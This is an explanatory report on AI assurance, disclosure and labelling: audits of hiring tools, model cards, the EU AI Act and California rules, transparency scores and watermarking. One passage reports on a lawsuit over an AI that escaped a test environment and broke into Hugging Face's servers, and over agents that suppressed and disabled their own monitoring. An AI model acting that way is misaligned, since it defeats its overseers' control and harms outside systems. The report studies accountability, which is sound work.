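# Practical Transparency and Assurance Controls for Deployed AI Systems

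## What transparency, controls and assurance mean for an AI system

Transparency, controls and assurance are three ways an organisation can answer for an AI system it builds or uses. An AI system is a model and the software, data, instructions and people around it that turn the model's output into an effect. Regulators are no longer the only ones who expect organisations to answer for these systems. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, describes investors who require assurance evidence before they commit money, insurers who weigh it when deciding what to cover, and procurement teams that have begun to treat AI governance as a contractual duty.

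Transparency means making information about a system available to someone who can use it, such as a regulator, a customer or an affected person. A control is a rule, check or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a stated failure. Assurance is confidence in a claim about a system, justified by comparing evidence with stated criteria.

Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The employer provides transparency by publishing a page that explains that it uses the tool, what the tool looks at and what happens to people near the bottom of the list. It also introduces a control by requiring a recruiter to review each rejection before the letter goes out. An applicant who knows about both still doesn't know whether recruiters open the files or notice when the tool has ranked a good candidate too low. To find out, someone has to compare a sample of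 rejections with the access logs, slip in some files that the tool has ranked wrongly, and count how many of those the recruiters correct. Assurance is checked evidence that the reviews happen and catch errors.

Human review is a common control. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without it. The paper also reports an experiment on human review in which 528 people worked through 1,526 screening scenarios. Participants had four minutes per scenario to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview, usually with recommendations from a simulated AI. They chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or even-handed ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Earlier hiring experience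 made no difference.

Field data from Denmark point the other way. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed nearly 59,000 candidate searches at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where recruiters could choose whether to consult a list of AI recommendations. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and recruiters who went through the recommendations before searching for themselves produced the fairest lists. The comparison is limited because recruiters decided for which jobs to consult the AI, the database hid names, photos and gender from them, and Kaya works for Jobindex. Still, much the same rule, that a person reviews the AI's suggestions, seems to have helped here but did little good in the other setting, so an employer cannot tell from the wording of its rule whether it will help.

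### From claim to conclusion

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) notes that the word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The accountants' definition is still the most exact. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, requires five elements in any assurance engagement: a relationship between three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report. The three parties are the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it and the people who will rely on the result. For an AI system, the reasoning reduces to four steps, in order: claim, criteria, evidence and conclusion.

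In the CV example, the claim might be that recruiters review every rejection and correct the tool's mistakes. The criteria make this claim checkable by requiring that, over six months, a recruiter opens every file before rejection and recruiters catch at least nine in ten planted errors. The evidence is the logs, the planted files and interviews with the recruiters. The conclusion is a statement of how far the evidence meets the criteria, for a named version of the tool and a named period.

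If the claim is missing or vague, as in "our tool is fair", nobody knows what to test. At a conference reported in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, said that evaluation is impossible without absolute clarity about how the organisation will use the system. For example, evidence that a tool ranks warehouse staff well is poor support for using it on nurses.

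Missing criteria are harder to spot, since much testing can go on without them. The UK government holds that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", yet its own example omits a criterion. An imaginary auditor finds that a candidate-sifting model tends to pass people from one area, which could stand in for ethnicity, age or disability, but the example doesn't specify how much skew would have been acceptable. Criteria can also be present and wrong. ICAEW's *The five elements* lists the marks of suitable criteria as relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability, and the criteria for hiring tests are often incomplete. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight widely used AI platforms and found that several which looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Even a useless tool that shuffled CVs at random would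 treat every group alike. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for such work, the requirements come before the audit, which stops an assessor from choosing the measure after seeing the scores.

Evidence most often fails because it is about the wrong thing. A signed policy, for example, proves that the policy exists but not that anyone follows it. Evidence can also fail because the sample is too small. If a tester plants ten errors and requires recruiters to catch at least nine, recruiters who catch only 70% of errors on average would pass about 15% of the time. If the tester plants a hundred and requires ninety, the same recruiters would almost never pass. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test because the auditor's choice of threshold governs how often a sound system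 fails and how often an unsound one passes.

Without a conclusion, the employer has a dashboard of numbers, but nobody has stated whether they are good enough. A conclusion can also go beyond its evidence, as when a vendor presents one test of one version as proof that the product is safe. According to ISO/IEC, a proper statement of conformity conveys assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee.

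### Who builds, who uses and who checks

A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. The vendor of the CV tool is a provider and the employer is a deployer. This arrangement is usual because, as techUK observes, most organisations buy AI rather than build it. The distinction matters because each organisation holds different evidence. The vendor knows how it built the ranking and can test it in isolation, but only the employer has records of what its recruiters did with the results. Often the vendor also rents a language model from another company and cannot inspect it.

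Assessors fall into three groups according to their relation to what they assess. In a first-party assessment, an organisation examines itself or its own product. In a second-party assessment, a customer examines its supplier, as when the employer tests the vendor's tool before signing. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. ISO/IEC clarify that a consultant who carries out an internal audit on an organisation's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

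Cen and Alur define these terms differently. They reserve "third party" for auditors whom the audited organisation has not hired, such as regulators and journalists, and use "external" for independent auditors whom it has. Under the ISO/IEC definition, which the following sections use, a certification body that the vendor pays can count as a third party as long as the vendor does not control it. Whether the vendor pays the auditor is therefore a separate question, and a serious one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, says auditors should disclose their financial ties and calls for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

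### Audit and assurance

Sources differ on whether an audit is part of assurance or an alternative to it. In accounting, ICAEW describes the audit of financial statements as one type of assurance engagement. Similarly, the UK government's online catalogue lists compliance audits and bias audits among eleven assurance techniques for AI. Brundage and colleagues define audits as a kind of assessment intended to provide assurance.

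In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose an assurance framework and distinguish assurance from audit. They describe an audit as a punitive review of outcomes, mostly after release, whereas assurance also covers the process behind the outcomes, continues throughout a system's life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that an audit can be a major part of assurance, and that other researchers use "audit" for the whole. At the ICAEW conference, a speaker from the British Standards Institution said his organisation typically prefers the term "conformity assessment", and in Szpruch's view there is no fixed definition of AI assurance yet.

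The contrast that Kim and colleagues draw is mostly one of spirit, and it does not fit established practice well, because auditors routinely examine processes and management systems. Below, "audit" means an examination against stated criteria that ends in reported findings. An audit is one way to produce assurance, alongside testing, monitoring and certification.

### Why AI is harder to assure than ordinary software

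Programmers write the rules of a payroll program, so a tester can trace a wrong payslip to one of them. A CV-ranking model instead learns its behaviour from data, including behaviour that nobody asked for. For example, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI evaluators prefer those applications regardless of the candidate's quality. Adding a rule does not reliably remove such behaviour. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that when five models were tested on Japanese CVs, candidates with women's names scored higher, and explicit instructions to be fair did not remove the bias.

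Output also varies between runs because many language models choose their words partly by chance. The same CV can receive two different scores, so a single trial is weak evidence of how the system behaves. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) warns that a slight change to the instructions can also bring out a bias that earlier tests missed.

Context is perhaps the most awkward factor, because it undermines even honest and competent tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) starts with a simple set-up from earlier research, in which a model is told not to discriminate and judges CVs that differ only in signs of race or gender. Leading models of the time showed little bias in this test. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer would supply, such as a company name, a paragraph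 on its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias and gave neutral-sounding grounds for each decision. Removing names would not have been enough, because the models also inferred race from the college on a CV. Newer models may behave differently, but a deployer would have to test them in its own setting to know.

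Finally, the system can change after it is tested. A supplier can replace the underlying model without any action by the employer, and earlier test results then describe a product that is no longer in use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks because of changes to the model, the surrounding software or the way people use the system. They propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions end.

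### What makes a measure practical

A long list of measures would help with these problems in principle. Five questions separate the ones an organisation can put to use.

1. Can an ordinary organisation do it now? "Ordinary" means one with no AI researchers on its staff and no access to the inside of the model. Karvonen and Marks cut the bias they had found to below 2.5% by editing the model's internal representations of race and gender, which is impressive and out of reach for an employer that rents its tool. Hiring help is not straightforward either: the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance firms that struggle to find qualified people, and technical standards that are still in development.

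2. Can someone else check the result? A published score is of little use if no outsider can repeat the test. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need, at the least, to be able to put their own inputs into a system and observe what comes out. Access of that kind would reveal a good deal about the CV tool and nothing about whether recruiters read the files, so the employer's records have to be open to inspection as well. Assurance firms told the UK government that lack of access to information holds them back.

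3. Does it hold up when the organisation wants to look good? A vendor that may pick its own test can pick the simple one in Karvonen and Marks's study and pass it truthfully. Brundage and colleagues find that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on their private information, and they want auditors to set the measures themselves.

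4. Does it keep pace with changes to the system? An annual check of a tool that its supplier updates every month covers a small part of the year. A measure does better here if a change of model triggers it, or if it runs all the time.

5. Is there evidence that it changes outcomes? Evidence of this sort is the scarcest. Kim and colleagues found that most existing approaches to evaluating AI systems lack any empirical proof of usefulness or effect, and some may do damage: the roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may rely on measures that could cause harm. For the recruiter's review of rejections, one of the better-studied controls, the evidence is an experiment in which people copied the machine's bias and a Danish job portal where they seem to have reduced it.

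## Documentation and public disclosure by AI developers

An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool learns about it mostly from documents written by the vendor and by the developer of the language model inside the tool. Later tests and audits usually start from the claims in these documents, so they tend to miss what the documents leave out.

### The documents

Five kinds are in common use.

| Document | Contents | Author | Main readers |
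|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Origin and make-up of a dataset, how people collected and cleaned it, suitable uses | Whoever assembled the dataset | Developers deciding whether to train on it |
| Model card | A model's design, intended uses, test results and known limits | The model's developer | People choosing a model |
| System card | Tests for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and the safeguards around the model at release | The model's developer | Researchers, regulators, journalists |
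| AI bill of materials | Machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets, software parts and licences | The developer, or a program that reads the developer's files | Security and purchasing teams |
| Technical file | Detailed record of design, training and testing | The provider | Regulators and business customers, usually in confidence |

Datasheets began as an academic proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2018, and model cards as one by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in 2019. On Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, the card is a readme file. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found a card in 66% of about three million model repositories, but did not check whether the cards contained anything useful. It also cites an analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which only 3.47% described the source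 data.

System cards are longer and vary considerably. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the release documents for five leading models of the time. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including attacks by several outside organisations and assessments of biological risk. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered the risks of letting the model act on its own and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a good score without doing the task. Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised topics including environmental footprint and safeguards. A reader comparing the three on one risk may find far more detail in one than in another.

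Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, explain that a model card mainly describes behaviour and intended use, while a bill of materials presents supply-chain information in a form that software can read. If researchers find malicious code in a popular model, a company with bills of materials for all its products can search them for that model. With model cards alone, someone would have to read each card and hope that its author had listed the components.

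### What the law requires, in public and in confidence

Public disclosure lets anyone compare a developer's claims with other evidence, but competitors, attackers and copyright lawyers also read it. Confidential disclosure can include more detail, but outsiders cannot spot mistakes in it.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses both. Its Article 53 covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. As Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise it, the developer of such a model must do four things:

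- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give usage information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the training data on an official template.

Of these, only the summary has to be public. Developers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model carries "systemic risk". A model is automatically placed in that class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026. High-risk systems, which include hiring tools, will need a separate technical file, but lawmakers have postponed that requirement to 2027–2028.

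Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are mandatory. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a signatory fills in a model documentation form, which covers matters such as the training process, computing resources and energy use. It must keep the form up to date and retain old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. Companies that build on the model can ask for the documentation and should receive it within 14 days. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also request it, but signatories don't have to publish the form.

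In the hiring example, a vendor that builds on a signatory's model can get the form in two weeks. The employer, which only uses the finished tool, gets nothing directly from this measure and should use its contract with the vendor to require the information it needs.

For models with systemic risk, the code also requires a safety framework, which sets out how the developer will assess severe risks, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do if the risk exceeds that level. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework and review the framework at least every 12 months.

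California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener traced the approach to a governor-convened working group whose motto was "trust, but verify". Ziosi and colleagues explain in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) that, in practice, this means companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check what they say.

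*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Yet in November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still treated some basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports.

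Developers also revise their frameworks after publishing them. When a California developer makes a material change, it has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification, and signatories of the EU code must send each update to the AI Office. Neither regime requires a list of what changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions, and compared the changes with what each developer had announced. He found that 64% of material changes went unannounced if an announcement must let readers learn both that a commitment changed and in which direction, and 30% if mentioning the general topic is enough. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were more likely to leave a weakening unannounced than a strengthening (70% against 52%).

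The coding should be treated with some caution because a language model did the first pass, Zhu adjudicated the doubtful cases, and no second person coded independently. Zhu proposes that developers list each change, which would take little effort, and the case for doing so does not depend on the exact percentages. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons that show every edit between successive versions of its main framework.

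### How much developers disclose

The best-known measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual score for developers of large models that others build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the inputs to a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. One indicator is whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed training data. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

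The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how their models are used and what effects they have. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

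The 2025 result is much lower than the 2024 average of 58, but at least three changes in the measurement make the two hard to compare.

Only nine of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged. Another 55 were new, and the researchers reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but it now has to list the capabilities for which it specifically optimised the model in the later stages of training.

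The set of companies scored also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists four low-scoring newcomers: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. The other nine companies average about 49, which closes roughly half the gap with the 2024 average.

Finally, fewer companies took part. All nine returning companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to write the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral from public sources. Mistral's score fell by 37 points. A company that writes its own report can release facts it had never published, as companies did in 2024 on an average of 16.6 indicators.

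Some of the decline in disclosure is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them a year later. The index is good evidence that disclosure in 2025 was low by a demanding standard, but it doesn't reliably measure how far disclosure had fallen. Rescoring the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators that overlap with the 2024 list would give a better estimate.

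Scores also depend heavily on the scorer's priorities. Mamirov and colleagues built an automated pipeline that searched public sources on 50 models. Three language models graded each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority vote decided. The whole exercise cost less than $3. xAI scored about 80%, among the best results, although it had tied for last place in the index. The index scored Grok 3, and the pipeline reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1. The weights also differed. Safety evaluation and critical risks made up 45% of the pipeline's marks, whereas about a third of the index concerns inputs such as data and compute. The 80% score doesn't measure legal compliance either, because the pipeline's legal baseline was the AI Act's list for high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have their own list.

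In a separate review of 100 Hugging Face model cards, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture and test metrics, while about 60% covered bias or out-of-scope uses, often superficially.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the AI Act's documentation requirements. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers considered the Act from the start, scored highest with 38. One model is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the view that planning for documentation is easier than reconstructing it later.

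Documentation is weaker further down the supply chain. Erfan and colleagues used an open-source generator to produce a bill of materials for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, then scored the bills for completeness. The mean score was 54 out of 100, but this overstates how well the repositories are documented, because a fifth of the points are for required fields, such as a serial number, that every bill included. The mean was under 20% on the part that draws on the model card, which includes training data, limitations and ethical considerations. Only 211 bills contained a description with real content. Some fields may be blank because the generator missed information that the owner wrote in an unexpected place, but a company that relies on automatic tools would still lack that information.

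To look for signs that the AI Act had changed behaviour, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched 4.2 million Hugging Face repository cards as they stood in September 2026, about a month after fines became possible. They found 1,394 that referred to the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,129 made a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically in a sentence or a paragraph. Many owners either claimed compliance or passed responsibility to users, and few explained how they had met a requirement. The count does not measure how many owners break the law, because an owner can comply without naming the Act, and many may be exempt or believe they are. It does suggest that buyers who look for evidence of compliance on Hugging Face will seldom find any.

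### Does disclosure make developers accountable?

The argument for compulsory disclosure rests on four premises: developers give the information that outsiders need, the information is true, it reaches someone able to act on it, and that person's actions change the developer's conduct. Accountability fails if any of these premises is false. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines rules on training data and identifies three fallacies, or gaps, that together concern all four premises.

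**Developers give the information that outsiders need.** Shen and colleagues find a "specification gap" between the purpose of a rule and what it requires developers to disclose. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book learns only that the data included some copyrighted works. She would need a way to look up her title, which no current policy requires developers to offer. Developers also have a reason to withhold this information, because an honest answer can lead to a copyright suit, while the penalty for not disclosing under California's unfair competition law is at most $2,500 per violation. This is consistent with the index, in which training data is among the topics companies disclose least about.

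AI developers' disclosures may be false and go uncorrected. Shen and colleagues call this weakness an "enforcement gap" and illustrate it with food labels, the model for many proposals about AI. When the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check from outside than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure. A model may have memorised a text and still not reproduce it when asked, and models can also complete passages word for word that were never in their training data. Querying a model cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data. Transparency scores do not fill this gap, because they reward companies for disclosing information but leave its accuracy largely untested.

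**Disclosure reaches someone able to act.** This premise and the next fall under the "impact gap". American home loans come with some 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm the borrowers they are meant to protect. Shen and colleagues conclude that rules on AI should target intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret technical material for everyone else. But intermediaries are not always there. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions on all of Hugging Face that reported an alleged breach of the AI Act. One user started ten of them, and in three cases other people reported that user as spam.

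Disclosure can fail to change a developer's practices even when customers object to what they read. Customers can punish a bad practice only if they can switch to another product. If every model that writes good news copy was trained on copyrighted articles, a publisher who objects has no alternative to buy. Developers may also respond in ways lawmakers did not want. After the United States made sesame a compulsory allergen on food labels, more products listed it, since over-reporting was less likely to bring a penalty than omitting it. An AI developer could likewise list thousands of sources in no useful order, or disclose only that it used "publicly available online content".

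These are serious objections, but Shen and colleagues want governments to improve disclosure rules rather than abandon them. They want each rule to serve one clear purpose, use a standard format and have a responsible agency with enough money to enforce it. The EU's template for training-data summaries already supplies a format. Their evidence also comes from disclosures about training data, which are among the hardest to verify. If a developer publishes its test code and prompts, others can repeat the test. Outsiders can also check whether a developer ran an evaluation it had promised to run before release. Such disclosures could satisfy the second premise, though Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations.

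Researchers and regulators, not only consumers, read these documents. Because developers' commitments were public, Zhu, a single researcher, could show that developers had been loosening them. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general alleges OpenAI's promises about safety are deceptive. The suit cites the company's own disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI had little reason to invent this, and an official with the power to sue read it and acted. Whether OpenAI's conduct changes as a result depends on the court and the company. OpenAI says the suit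 singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The case may also lead other developers to conclude that candour is dangerous and publish less, much as copyright suits discourage them from describing their data. This is probably the best reason to make disclosure compulsory, because a voluntary system lets silent companies avoid a risk that candid ones take on, while a duty applies to both if it is enforced.

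Expense seems a weaker excuse for not disclosing. IBM met all 34 of the index's indicators on inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to companies' own choices. Litigation and competition are real deterrents, but IBM disclosed this information despite them.

Ziosi and colleagues make a different case for disclosure, one that doesn't depend on anyone reacting to it immediately. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they regulate early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Compulsory disclosure builds up evidence in the meantime, so that later rules can be based on what happened. This benefit depends on the evidence being true, and Ziosi and colleagues say that California has yet to strengthen the evaluation and assessment bodies that would check it.

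## Notices, labels, explanations and public registers

Developers write model cards and safety frameworks mainly for specialists. Someone who chats with a bank's online assistant, sees a picture of a flood on a news site or fails to get a loan needs something much shorter, and needs it while it can still make a difference. Four tools serve people in that position:

- A notice tells a person that an AI system is in use. She can then ask for a human, double-check the answer or go elsewhere.
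- A label tells a viewer that AI made or altered a particular picture, recording or text, so that he can decide how far to trust it as a record of something that happened.
- An explanation gives the reasons for a decision about one person, who can use it to correct a mistake, contest the outcome or improve her chances next time.
- A public register lists the AI systems that an organisation uses, usually a public body. Residents and journalists can use it to find systems that never contact anyone directly.

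### What Article 50 requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act governs notices and labels. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and divides the work between providers and deployers, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* set out:

- Providers must design systems that deal directly with people, such as chatbots, so that people learn they are dealing with AI.
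- Providers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, so that software can detect where the output came from.
- Deployers must tell people when they use AI to read their emotions or to sort them by biometric data, such as facial features.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, and also AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The chatbot duty does not apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, in the wording that Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces. The duty also gives no notice to people whose loan applications or CVs are scored by a program in the background, because the program does not interact with them. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's separate duty to inform people about high-risk systems. New York City has its own rule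 on notices to job applicants.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The law firm DLA Piper explains in *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) that the subject need not be a real, identifiable individual. A convincing photo of an invented politician can count as a deepfake, but a picture of an imaginary species does not.

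Generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the extension covered only the machine-readable marks, so deployers had to label deepfakes from August. All four duties now apply in full. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

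The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but doesn't specify a technique. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, gives more detail, with one section for providers and another for deployers. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance, though signing it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must persuade the authorities that its own measures are adequate, and different national authorities may assess it separately.

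The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 266 signatories: 103 signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. The deployers include Lufthansa, the European Court of Auditors and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites. xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place in the 2025 transparency index, are not on the list, though the law also binds them.

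### How the layers of marking work

Suppose a local news site uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of the town square under water, then publishes it. Under the code, four things should happen to the picture.

First, the generator attaches metadata, a small record inside the file that marks the image as AI-generated. The provider signs and time-stamps this record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the record. According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, the only existing technology that meets the code's criteria is C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's origin and later edits. Signed metadata can carry a lot of detail and is hard to forge, but it is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the record, so the new file looks like any other picture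 without metadata.

Second, the generator adds an imperceptible watermark to the image itself, for example by slightly shifting the values of many pixels. The watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. It usually carries less information than metadata, and reading it requires a detector built for that particular watermark.

Text is harder to watermark because it has no pixels to adjust. In one well-known method, the software uses a secret key at each step to divide the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) into two equal groups, and makes the model favour one of them, which researchers call green. Unmarked text should be about 50% green. Longer marked passages are easier to identify. If marked text is 70% green, a marked passage of 200 tokens has 140 green ones, and the chance that an unmarked passage of the same length would have at least that many is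 below one in 100 million. A marked passage of 20 tokens has 14 green ones, and about one in 17 unmarked passages of that length would have at least that many.

Rewriting also weakens the signal. If someone replaces half the words in the 200-token passage, the green count falls to around 120. Roughly one unmarked passage in 350 would reach that count by chance, so a teacher who used it as the threshold for thousands of essays would accuse several innocent students.

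The code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking. Longer plain text needs only a watermark, because it cannot carry metadata. Providers may restrict the detector for such text to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because its results can mislead.

Third, the provider supplies a tool that detects both kinds of mark. The provider can publish a specification for others to implement, offer downloadable software or run an online service. Detection must normally be free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge someone who makes unusually many requests, but regulators, the media, researchers and civil society groups must always have free access. Where feasible, the result must identify which mark the tool found, which helps because a valid signature and a faint watermark deserve different degrees of trust.

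A fact-checker who finds the flood picture without its metadata may now have to try one company's detector after another, as IPTC notes. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They can agree on a standard way to route queries, embed a public "signpost" that identifies the right detector, run a shared detector, or use an equally effective alternative. Even then, a negative result from every detector won't prove that a camera took the picture, because someone may have removed the marks or used a generator that never added any. Some tools are designed to recognise AI content without relying on marks, but Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider them mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

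Finally, the news site adds a visible label, since its readers can see neither the metadata nor the watermark. The label must show the letters "AI" and be noticeable when a reader first sees the picture, without a click. The EU offers a free icon in three versions: "AI" alone, "AI" with "generated", and "AI" with "modified". User tests in several member states found that the versions with an added word were clearer and easier to notice, but the code only encourages deployers to add the word. An audio deepfake needs a spoken disclaimer at the start, and a video deepfake needs a label at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals for people who join late or see only a clip. For an evidently artistic or satirical work, a notice in the credits or on an exhibition leaflet can be enough.

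Combining layers helps because different events destroy them. A screenshot removes the metadata but may leave the watermark. Heavy editing can damage the watermark, but the metadata survives if the software follows C2PA. Cropping can cut off the label but leave both machine-readable marks in place. Bontcheva and colleagues conclude that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements for most content that can spread online, and they require at least two machine-readable layers for it. They exempt plain text and products that keep their output inside a closed environment, and they allow a single technique if the provider can show that it works as well as the combination.

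Providers are mostly responsible for establishing how well the combination works. The code requires them to test marks against compression, cropping, printing and scanning, and deliberate attacks, including one that copies a watermark onto a genuine photo to discredit the photo. But the code sets no maximum error rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test against their own. The results are therefore first-party evidence, and a provider may choose tests it will pass. Authorities can ask for the documentation and for access to the tools.

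The treatment of text has a further weakness. The news site need not label an AI-written article on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Media companies can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must name the responsible person or organisation and describe their review process, but they need not document individual reviews. An inspector could therefore confirm that the process exists but not whether anyone read the article. DLA Piper expects the exception to be most useful to organisations that can produce evidence of a real editorial process. A log of who approved each article would provide some of that evidence.

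### What happens to marks and labels in practice

After publication, the flood picture may pass through a content management system, an advertising agency and several social networks. Any of them can strip the metadata, often just by compressing the file. Under the code, a provider must make best efforts to preserve metadata on material that users feed into its AI system, and must forbid users to tamper with it. The code only encourages platforms and search engines, where most people would see the picture, to preserve the metadata.

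Tests from before Article 50 applied suggest that encouragement is not enough. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with C2PA metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real footage, and it did so in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that major platforms had correctly labelled about 30% of the just over 500 AI-generated items it posted to them. Neither test measures how platforms behave now that the duties apply. Repeating the tests would take few resources and would show more than counting signatures does.

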